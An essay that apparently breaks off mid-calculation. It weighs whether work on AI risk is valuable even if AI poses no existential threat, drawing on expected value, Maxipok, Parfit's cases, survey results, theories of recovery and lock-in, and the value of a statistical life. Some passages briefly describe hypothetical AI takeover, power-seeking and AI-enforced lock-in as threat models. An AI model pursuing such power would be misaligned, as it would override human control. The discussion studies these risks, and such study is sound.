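# The value of work on risks that may not be existential: AI compared with asteroid impact

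## What the question is and the argument in outline

Work on AI risk is the research, policy and institution-building intended to keep artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. Many who do or fund this work fear most that AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026), a philosopher who is himself a sceptic, counts among the worried the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies that have put significant resources into the problem. If the sceptics are right that AI never threatened humanity's existence, did the people who worked against that threat waste their effort, as a space agency would if it deflected an asteroid that was going to miss?

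People who are worried about AI use the asteroid comparison more often than those who doubt the risk. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an inbound asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He wrote that people would rush to deflect it, yet a survey that found the same numbers among AI researchers about AI had met mostly with "denial, mockery, and resignation". The doubter uses the same scenario but supposes that the asteroid would have missed Earth anyway, so the deflection mission saves no lives.

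One reply is that we should judge precautions by what people knew when they took them. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, before which some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a real risk at the time because decisions have to rest on the evidence available. That seems right, and it would mean the space agency was not foolish. But it justifies only the decision, since the mission still saved no one. The argument about AI makes the stronger claim that the work does real good even if AI was never going to end humanity or ruin its future.

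### Existential and non-existential catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The idea comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which covered outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) added that the extinction must be premature and that the lost potential is potential for "desirable future development". *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) defines existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and divides it into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia.

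In an example of extinction from Bostrom's 2002 paper, someone asks a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) describes a case of permanent ruin without extinction, in which an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take control of the whole world and never loses it, so that most people who will ever live spend their lives in misery. Greaves includes such cases because analysts of existential risk worry about them at least as much as about extinction.

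Existential risk concerns more than our biological species. Convergence Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as counting any new moral agents we give rise to as part of "humanity". On that reading, a future in which AI systems succeed us is not automatically an existential catastrophe, though it could easily be one.

Existential catastrophes differ from other disasters in being permanent. Bostrom's examples of disasters that humanity could recover from include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, both of which he calls extremely horrible. A non-existential catastrophe, then, is very large harm, up to billions of deaths, from which humanity eventually recovers. Greaves points out that because the distinction depends on what eventually happens, someone living just after an AI-assisted takeover of the world could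 not be certain whether it was existential, since the dictatorship might turn out to be short. The claim that AI will not cause an existential catastrophe is therefore compatible with nearly any horror that eventually ends.

The related term "global catastrophe" has no settled meaning. Sundaram and Mani (2025) collect several thresholds in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. Bostrom and Ćirković set theirs at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss, which Baum (2009) describes as rough in a review of their book. The Global Challenges Foundation, a nonprofit, proposed the loss of at least 10% of the world's population. Kemp and colleagues proposed 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. With about 8 billion people alive, 25% is 2 billion deaths, 200 times the number Bostrom and Ćirković require. The 1918 influenza pandemic easily meets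 the first threshold but falls short of the second, since Sundaram and Mani put its highest estimate at 100 million deaths, or 5.4% of the population at the time. The Black Death would meet both.

Some definitions do not use a death toll. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has used "global catastrophic risks" for anything that could worsen humanity's very long-term course, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. Because that usage includes existential catastrophes, "non-existential catastrophe" is the safer term for harm that humanity survives.

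Bostrom's 2013 paper has a grid that shows how these categories fit together. One axis is scope, or how many people a harm reaches, which runs from one person through a region or group, the world and many generations to nearly all future generations ("pan-generational"). The other is severity, which runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, where crushing means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. A fatal car crash is crushing but personal in scope, while extinction is in the far corner of the grid because it is both crushing and pan-generational. Bostrom does not place a pandemic, but by his definitions one like that of 1918 is global in scope and endurable for the population as a whole, though crushing for those it kills. Existential risks occupy only the far corner, so even if a sceptic is right that AI does not belong there, it could still belong in the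 large area next to it, where a disaster can reach the whole world without being permanent.

### Expected value and the baseline

The grid leaves out probability, which Bostrom treats as a third dimension. The usual way to combine probability with size is to calculate expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 100 million people and a 90% chance of killing nobody. The expected toll is 10 million deaths. A safety programme that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9% lowers the expected toll to 9 million, so it saves a million lives in expectation. The programme will probably change nothing, but it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 100 million people.

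That calculation compares the programme with a baseline, which is what would happen if nobody did the work. Getting the baseline wrong can ruin the estimate. If AI companies would have brought the risk down to 9.5% anyway, because customers dislike dangerous products, then that is the baseline and the programme is worth only half a million lives. For an asteroid that is going to miss, the baseline toll is zero, so no deflection mission can reduce it.

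### "Unlikely" and "impossible"

People who doubt that AI is an existential risk may mean that an existential catastrophe from AI is unlikely, or that it cannot happen. The estimated value of work on AI risk depends heavily on which they mean.

Suppose the example also includes a 1% chance that AI causes extinction, which the same programme lowers to 0.9%. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, this adds 8 million expected lives saved to the earlier 1 million. If extinction is a hundred times less likely, as a doubter might argue, the programme lowers the chance from 0.01% to 0.009%. The extra benefit then falls to 80,000 expected lives, and most of the programme's value comes from reducing the risk of the non-existential catastrophe.

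But this holds only if we leave future people out. Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives, assuming it stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. On that figure, the doubter's tiny reduction is worth 100 billion lives, and the existential term is again far larger than everything else. The usual case for working on extinction risk therefore still applies to someone who counts future lives this way and thinks extinction is improbable, unless they put its probability at zero.

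Some people think the probability is zero or close to it. Tegmark's label for them is "There is no asteroid", and he reports often hearing that machines with general human-level intelligence are impossible. Thorstad cites Landgrebe and Smith, whose 2022 book is titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*.

Many sceptics defend a weaker claim, though. Thorstad criticises the argument that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He replies that an agent can find power useful and still decline to grab it, much as he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He concludes that the leading arguments fail to show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. This is a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk, perhaps by a lot, but it does not prove that AI is safe. Similarly, a scientist at the RAND Corporation,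 a research organisation that works on national security, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction by AI would not be easy to bring about, which is a weaker claim than that it is impossible.

Even someone who believes AI cannot cause extinction should probably not put the risk at zero. Bostrom, drawing on work by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, notes that when an analysis gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the analysis contains a hidden mistake may be much larger than that probability. If someone is 99% sure of a proof that AI cannot cause extinction, and would put the risk at 1% if the proof were flawed, their overall estimate is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. This is the same estimate as that of the doubter who called extinction unlikely rather than impossible.

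I suspect few people are entitled to strike out the existential term entirely.

 It is still useful to grant them the zero, because whatever value the work then has cannot depend on extinction or permanent ruin.

### The argument in five premises

With the existential term set to zero, the case for working on AI risk needs five premises.

1. **Non-existential catastrophes are bad enough to merit priority.** This fails if only existential catastrophes should set our priorities, as on a strict reading of Bostrom's rule of thumb Maxipok (maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe).
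2. **AI may well cause serious harm even if it is not existential.** This fails if AI's lesser harms are likely to stay small.
3. **That danger persists if nothing is done.** This fails if the danger passes by itself, as a missing asteroid does, or if ordinary commercial and legal pressure would remove it.
4. **Available work reduces it.** This fails if work aimed at existential catastrophe has no carry-over to lesser harms, or if the work makes matters worse.
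5. **The work compares well with other uses of the same resources.** This fails if the same people and money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

If all five hold, work on AI risk deserves priority even though AI threatens neither extinction nor permanent ruin.

The first premise can appeal even to people who care greatly about the far future. A post on the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, grants that whether civilisation fulfils its long-run potential has overwhelming moral importance, but still defends Open Philanthropy's decision to work on catastrophes that do not directly threaten extinction.

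Some people who reject the existential worry still support the second premise. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a sceptical essay from 2023, describes extinction by a rogue AI as purely hypothetical but calls "even massive death" from the misuse of less advanced AI a real possibility. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. This count is weak evidence about catastrophes, since a thousand small accidents do not show that AI could cause a disaster that kills millions. The premise has to rest mainly on what more capable systems could do, or what people could do with them.

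The asteroid comparison mainly challenges the third premise, and Tegmark's own article suggests where the comparison may fail. He lists cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the spread of autonomous weapons as dangers that AI poses before any superintelligence exists. These dangers would remain even without the superintelligence he compares to an asteroid. The premise also requires that they would persist without deliberate work against them, which is a separate question.

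The fourth premise is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against a sharp boundary between work on catastrophic or existential risks and work on other harms from AI. If the two kinds of work overlap in practice, we should expect some carry-over, but an argument about how to define a field cannot show how much. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right about a given project, its value in the sum could be negative. The online *List of arguments against working on AI safety* includes a similar worry that advocacy may draw more people into building powerful AI or worsen the race to build it.

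The same list includes the opportunity-cost objection, that some other problem is more pressing. Setting the existential term to zero strengthens this objection. People who chose AI over other causes because it might end humanity were often comparing it with other threats of that kind, such as engineered pandemics. Without that reason, work on AI also has to be compared with vaccines, malaria nets and everything else that saves lives now. Saving a million lives in expectation could still be a poor return if the programme costs enough.

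## Whether only extinction matters for the long-term future

The first premise of the argument is that non-existential catastrophes are bad enough to merit priority. A disaster that killed two billion people, for example, would be by far the worst event in history. The people most likely to reject the premise are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. They agree that such a disaster would be terrible, but they think extinction would be about a million times worse.

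### Why billions of deaths could count for little

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the comparison behind this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly anyone would rank them in that order, but Parfit asked whether the gap between peace and the 99% war is bigger than the gap between the 99% war and extinction. He expected most people to say it is, but he thought the second gap was bigger. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) quotes his reasoning that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so almost all of its possible history lies ahead.

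With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and leaves 80 million. If we count only people now alive, this is 99 times as many deaths as killing the survivors would add. But if we also count future people, using Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives on Earth, extinction means the loss of more than a million times as many lives as the 99% war.

This assumes that the survivors rebuild. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, the population would return to 8 billion after about 460 years. Suppose the recovery goes much worse, and humanity loses the equivalent of a thousand years. That is a millionth of the billion years behind Bostrom's estimate, or 10 billion lives. The total loss from the war and the slow recovery is then about 18 billion lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by two in a million saves 20 billion lives in expectation, so on these figures it is worth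 slightly more than preventing the war for certain.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considers a much larger future in which people leave Earth. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that each could support 10<sup>10</sup> people. That would allow 10<sup>23</sup> people to be alive at once, and more than 10<sup>13</sup> lives would be lost for every second such a civilisation is delayed. (If computers could run human minds, he estimates the loss at about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second.) Counted purely as lives, the death of everyone on Earth today would be a smaller loss than a delay of a thousandth of a second.

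Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas our actions could realistically change the date of colonisation by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, the same as the expected loss from one percentage point of extinction risk. He therefore thinks that utilitarians, who aim to maximise total well-being, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". By his count, a disaster that sets humanity back a thousand years would mean the loss of an enormous number of lives, but only a tiny fraction of those that extinction would.

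Bostrom concludes from this that people should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without existential catastrophe. He calls this rule Maxipok. Someone who followed it strictly would ignore any harm from which humanity recovers, including an AI disaster that killed billions, unless the harm also changed the chance of an existential catastrophe.

The argument assumes that creating additional happy people is good and that lives in the far future matter about as much as lives now. Many people reject these assumptions. Bostrom says the conclusion survives some discounting of the future, but he accepts that it changes for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. To them, extinction is bad mainly because it would shorten each current life by about 40 years, unless people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the colonised universe. He considers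 a loss of that size roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. The future at stake is also smaller if, as Thorstad argues, continuing dangers would probably end humanity long before the billion years were up.

### How people judge Parfit's cases

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that Parfit's guess about most people was right for the people it surveyed. The researchers put a version of the three cases to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford. They replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and had the lesser catastrophe kill 80% of people rather than 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last (83% of the British control group) then said which gap was bigger, the one between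 no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second gap as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Only 23% of the British control group and 19% of the American one did so. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to read altered versions. In one version, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to think about long-term consequences, and in a fourth, humanity would have a very long and wonderful future if it survived, including after the 80% catastrophe. The researchers also recruited 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

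Share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking:

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
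| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the victims and neglect the future. The zebra version supports the claim about victims, since people presumably feel less for zebras, and the reminder supports the claim about the future. The evidence from sterilisation is weaker, because the effect in the American sample fell just short of statistical significance.

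Some participants in the control group may have reasonably thought that extinction adds less harm because they suspected that losing 80% of humanity would wreck the future anyway. Their version did not mention recovery, whereas the version with the wonderful future guaranteed it. The jump to 77% suggests that most people would agree with Parfit if they shared his picture of the future. It does not mean that the control group was mistaken, because the wonderful-future version gave participants new facts.

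The public's priorities seem harder to change. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but thought it would need to be 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered their median threshold for extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group, but they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other current problems than the control group did. These results suggest that a case for work on AI risk would persuade more people if it did not depend on Parfit's answer, though surveys cannot settle whether he was right.

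### Whether humanity would recover

In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, Beckstead (2015) explains why Open Philanthropy works on lesser catastrophes. He identifies two assumptions behind an exclusive focus on extinction. He grants the first, that the value of the very long-term future overwhelms all other moral considerations, but doubts the second, that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction with its long-term prospects more or less unchanged.

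Beckstead argues that disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people seem much more likely than extinction, so even if only a small share of them permanently derailed civilisation, they could threaten the future about as much as extinction does. He gives no figures for this, but suppose a pandemic has a 10% chance of killing hundreds of millions and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. If civilisation has a 1% chance of never recovering from the lesser pandemic, the two outcomes are equally dangerous to the long-term future. Beckstead guesses that recovery is significantly more likely than not, but he still puts the long-term threats from extinction and from lesser disasters in "the same rough ballpark" for nearly every risk he knows of.

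Part of Beckstead's doubt comes from how poorly anyone understands the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries. The historian David Christian told him that something like industrialisation was bound to happen once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between people and generations. Christian pointed to four regions that had little contact (Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific) and, in his view, developed along similar paths at different speeds. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe. Without it, he argued, other countries would never have developed antibiotics or digital computers. Survivors of a collapse would probably industrialise again if Christian is right, but perhaps not if Mokyr is.

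History offers few tests. Beckstead cites estimates that the Black Death killed between 17% and 45% of the world's population, while the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic each killed about 5% or less. Progress continued after all of them, but the Black Death came before the period of rapid progress and so could not have interrupted it. He compares us to someone with little experience of saplings who wants one to grow into a great redwood. If they cut off 40% of its branches, the sapling might well live, but they could not be confident that it would reach its full height.

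There is some good evidence on the other side. The introduction to *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The Black Death even seems to have helped many of its survivors. Colin Rust, a commenter on the GiveWell post, noted that wages rose and serfdom declined in Western Europe, and Alexandrie and Eden cite economic historians who found that ordinary living standards rose. Survivors of a modern catastrophe would also inherit books and machines, and know that electric power and antibiotics are possible.

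But survivors of a catastrophe might face problems that earlier societies did not. Beckstead suggests that during a long stall in science, civilisation could use up its fossil fuels before it found replacements, which would make it harder to industrialise again. Another disaster might strike while humanity was weak, or an authoritarian regime might take hold and use advanced technology to make its power permanent. He also worries that a poorer and more violent world would build dangerous technology, including AI, with less care. A catastrophe might help by serving as a warning, but he doubts that the lesson would extend far to other kinds of risk, since people cite the 1918 pandemic when arguing for pandemic preparation and much less when arguing about nuclear weapons.

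So recovery looks likely, but not certain enough for a longtermist to ignore the chance that it fails. With 10<sup>16</sup> lives at stake, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a disaster permanently ruins the future is an expected loss of 10 trillion lives, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

Even if civilisation recovered, the population might not. Alexandrie and Eden examine what three models of fertility imply if half of all people suddenly disappear. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so the survivors have more resources each and more children, and the population eventually returns to its old size. If social norms determine family size, the population stays at half of what it would otherwise have been. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists widely use for modern fertility, scarce labour raises wages, so parents give up more income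 when they spend time on children. In Alexandrie and Eden's version of that model, initial population losses above about 13% grow larger in the long run.

In the last two models, killing half of humanity eliminates at least half of the future, so it is at least half as bad as extinction rather than roughly a millionth as bad. This would overturn Parfit's comparison if the models held for as long as humanity lasts, which Alexandrie and Eden consider questionable. They calculate that, if the Barro-Becker model held indefinitely, spending $100 on a mix of malaria nets and investment would add 275 billion future lives, about a thousand times an earlier estimate for biosecurity. They do not ask readers to take that number literally, but the models do establish that longtermists cannot assume recovery follows from standard economics.

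### Lesser disasters as a source of existential risk

Ord's *The Precipice* uses the term "existential risk factors" for harms that make a later existential catastrophe more likely. A war between great powers could raise existential risk without itself destroying humanity, much as smoking raises the risk of heart disease. Countries at war might, for example, develop more dangerous weapons and stop cooperating against other threats. Ord estimated that the prospect of such a war effectively adds more than one percentage point to existential risk over the next century, which is more than most of the specific risks he examined.

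Suppose that an AI-assisted cyberattack starts a war that kills 100 million people and raises the chance of later extinction by one in ten thousand. Given the figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the added risk means an expected loss of a trillion lives, 10,000 times the war's death toll. A longtermist would therefore have a strong reason to prevent the war even if humanity would probably recover from it.

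Only some sceptics about AI can use this reason. A person may deny that AI could destroy humanity directly, yet accept that it could start a war that leaves humanity more vulnerable to engineered pathogens. The existential term would then be zero for AI as a direct cause, but not for the effects of AI as a whole. Someone who also sets the term to zero for indirect effects cannot use Beckstead's argument or Ord's, because in both, lesser disasters have weight only when they might lead to an existential catastrophe.

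Beckstead treats AI as a possible exception to his argument. For pandemics and nuclear war he thinks a lesser catastrophe is much more likely than extinction, but with very powerful AI the two might be about equally likely. He quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. Muehlhauser argued that people in well-stocked bunkers could outlast a virus or a nuclear war, whereas a superintelligent machine could seek out the survivors. If that is right, people who worry about AI have more reason to concentrate on extinction than people who worry about pandemics. But for anyone who doubts that AI could kill everyone, AI resembles the other risks, and Beckstead's case for attending to lesser catastrophes applies to it in full.

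Carl Shulman, who had reviewed a draft of the post, agreed that the two kinds of disaster often threaten the future to a similar degree. But he suggested that most institutions give extinction no special weight, so the best neglected opportunities may be in preventing extinction specifically. Beckstead replied that the two kinds seemed about equally neglected. In 2015 hardly anyone was working on loss of control over advanced AI, or on governments that might use it as a tool of oppression, though this may no longer be true of either problem.

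The choice may also be less sharp than this exchange implies. A forum post about the published version of Alexandrie and Eden's paper, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, notes that money spent on pandemic preparedness lowers the chances of both mild epidemics and extinction-level pandemics. The question of carry-over in the fourth premise is whether the same holds for AI.

### Lasting harm without an existential catastrophe

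Beckstead's 2015 argument is about disasters from which humanity might not recover. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that the future could be permanently worse, though not drastically so, without any such disaster. Work that prevents this could be very valuable to a longtermist even if it leaves existential risk unchanged. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, had objected that many kinds of action might affect humanity's long-term potential, and that Bostrom's argument does not show that reducing existential risk is the best of them.

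MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the government because it removes the risk. To see why this is a mistake, they split the value of an action into two parts:

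change in expected value = (*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>) × *K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub> × (*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>)

*P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript x stands for taking the action and b for the baseline. The world government raises *P* from 0.99 to 1. With *K*<sub>b</sub> set at 1, this adds 0.01 to the expected value of the future. But it also lowers *K* from 1 to 0.95, which subtracts 0.05, so the expected value falls by 0.04 overall. Under Maxipok, only the 0.01 gain from raising *P* counts.

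MacAskill and Assadi think we could safely ignore the second part if an assumption they call Dichotomy were true. On this assumption, almost all possible futures fall into two clusters, one with almost no value and one with some very high value, and nothing we do can change that. A future 5% worse than the best would then not be a realistic possibility, and we could help only by making the good cluster more likely.

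One defence of Dichotomy, suggested by Bostrom, is that any sufficiently good civilisation would eventually approach the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Even people who spent enormous wealth on moral aims could have the wrong aims, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

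Another defence is that there is a limit to how good the future can be. A hundred billion people living happily and freely might already be close to that limit, in which case most futures in which we survive would be nearly as good as possible. But there does not seem to be a similar limit to how bad the future can be. A world of suffering that is ten times larger seems about ten times worse, so bad futures could still differ greatly in value, and we would have good reason to make them less bad.

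The third defence is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, so that any civilisation that missed it would achieve comparatively little. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But in MacAskill and Assadi's own straw polls, people were generally unwilling to accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

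Their better argument against Dichotomy is that several groups may divide the future's resources. If the best use of resources is thousands of times better than the rest, and one group devotes 30% of all resources to it, the future has roughly 30% of its possible value, which puts it in neither cluster. This argument works whether or not people agree about what the best use is. It is weaker if there are millions of groups, because their differences might average out and leave little for anyone to influence. But a few groups seem more likely than millions to control advanced technology, so this objection probably isn't enough to defend Dichotomy.

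A longtermist could drop Dichotomy and still defend an exclusive focus on survival by arguing that the effects of everything else fade over time, including those of dictatorships and changes in values. MacAskill and Assadi call this persistence scepticism. They point out that this view would not support Maxipok, since the aim would be to keep civilisation going in some form. If AI systems killed humanity and carried on a civilisation of their own, that aim would be met, so the view gives no reason to work on AI alignment.

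MacAskill and Assadi reject persistence scepticism because they expect lock-in, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely to leave. Artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. Groups that settle distant star systems might also be able to defend them against much stronger attackers, so the first division of space between groups could last. Less permanent events could shape these outcomes. A dictator who secures power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and obtain the AI needed for lock-in during those twenty. MacAskill and Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction.

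That estimate rests on reasoning about technology that does not yet exist, and its main mechanism depends on very capable AI. People who think such AI is impossible have little reason to accept the estimate. But people who doubt, as Thorstad does, that AI systems would seize power for themselves can still accept that a government might use obedient AI systems to keep power for a very long time.

Maxipok's defenders can also reply that it was only a rule of thumb, as Bostrom called it, and that such a rule can give the wrong answer about an imaginary world government and still be the best guide available. MacAskill and Assadi propose that we avoid harmful lock-ins and improve any that occur, but following this advice requires a view about which values and institutions are better. The United States and China could far more easily agree that neither wants to end the world than agree on how to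 govern it. A defender might add that most lock-ins with predictable effects would destroy nearly all of the future's value, and so already count as existential catastrophes.

This reply seems right about how to use Maxipok, since someone with little time and no special information could do much worse than follow it. But on this reply, lasting harms can also matter when they are not existential. A rule of thumb gives us no reason to ignore such a harm when we can identify it and do something about it, so the reply does not justify the strict reading that only existential catastrophes should set our priorities.

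### Which lesser harms matter to a longtermist

Death tolls are a poor guide to which harms a longtermist should prevent. An AI-assisted cyberattack on hospitals and power grids might kill a million people. If the affected countries repaired the damage within a decade and relations between them did not suffer, the attack would matter far less for the long-term future than even a tiny change in existential risk. An AI-assisted coup in a powerful country might kill nobody and still matter far more than the cyberattack, because the new rulers could influence the first lasting world institutions or make a great-power war more likely.

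Some harms might or might not change the long-term future. If AI caused mass unemployment for twenty years and the economy then adjusted, the suffering would be serious, but the long-term future might look much the same. If those years discredited democracy in the countries that lead in AI, the effect could last much longer. An AI-designed pandemic that killed a billion people would probably not end civilisation, but there is too little evidence about recovery for a longtermist to treat it as a temporary setback.

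Longtermists can therefore accept the first premise for disasters that might leave humanity less able to survive or recover, and they have similar reasons to prevent lasting damage to institutions and values. For a disaster like the cyberattack, from which the survivors recover, the argument for prevention has to be based on the deaths it would cause.

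## What preventing a catastrophe is worth to people alive today

Governments regularly decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, for example when they set rules for cars or drinking water. Their method gives no weight to future generations and does not depend on whether humanity would recover from a catastrophe. If it justifies large efforts to prevent one, the first premise holds even for people who reject longtermism.

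### The value of a statistical life

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the method with an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life. It is not the price of a particular person's life, since someone facing certain death might give everything they own to survive.

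Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by studying their choices, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with later updates, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase reflects higher prices and incomes.

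If the value of a statistical life is about $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the person who faces it. If all 330 million Americans face the same risk, removing it is worth $33 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year. Preventing a very large disaster can therefore justify a great deal of spending, even if the disaster is unlikely.

### Two catastrophes with the same risk of death

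A 10% chance of a disaster that kills a random tenth of humanity gives each person a 1% risk of dying, the same as a 1% chance of a disaster that kills everyone. The expected number of deaths is 80 million in both cases. By this method, preventing either disaster is worth $100,000 per person.

For people alive today, the value of preventing an AI catastrophe depends on how likely it is to kill them, and whether it is existential matters little in itself. Suppose a sceptic thinks AI could kill a billion people but never all 8 billion. If they also think this disaster is eight times as likely as other people think extinction is, the expected number of deaths is the same, and so is the value of prevention to people alive today. A longtermist who uses Bostrom's estimate of future lives would still consider the chance of extinction more than a million times worse, provided that humanity would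 recover from the lesser disaster.

Prevention is worth much less to a sceptic who expects much smaller harms. If AI were certain to kill 10,000 people worldwide, each person's risk would be 1 in 800,000, and removing it would be worth $12.50 per person. So the method does not make every AI harm a priority, and the argument depends heavily on its second premise, that AI may well cause serious harm.

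The comparison also leaves out what happens to survivors. After the lesser disaster, nine-tenths of humanity would live with the loss of relatives and probably much of the economy, whereas extinction would leave nobody to suffer in this way. For someone who cares only about their own life, the 10% chance of the lesser disaster might therefore be slightly worse. But many people also care whether their families and countries continue after they die, which is a reason to fear extinction more.

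### Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life to argue that the US government spends far too little on preventing catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

No such catastrophe has ever happened, so the calculation uses Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe in the century. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1.85% per decade.

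They expect the world's population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would kill at least five in nine. If Americans are as exposed as everyone else, each has a 5/9 × 1.85% risk of dying in such a catastrophe within the decade. Adjusting for people who would die of other causes first makes the risk about 1%, roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

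Shulman and Thornley then propose a decade of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion. Most of the money would go to biosecurity, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. They allow up to $10 billion for reducing the risk of nuclear war and another $10 billion for AI safety research and governance. They think the programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

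Their cautious version of the calculation goes as follows:

1. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
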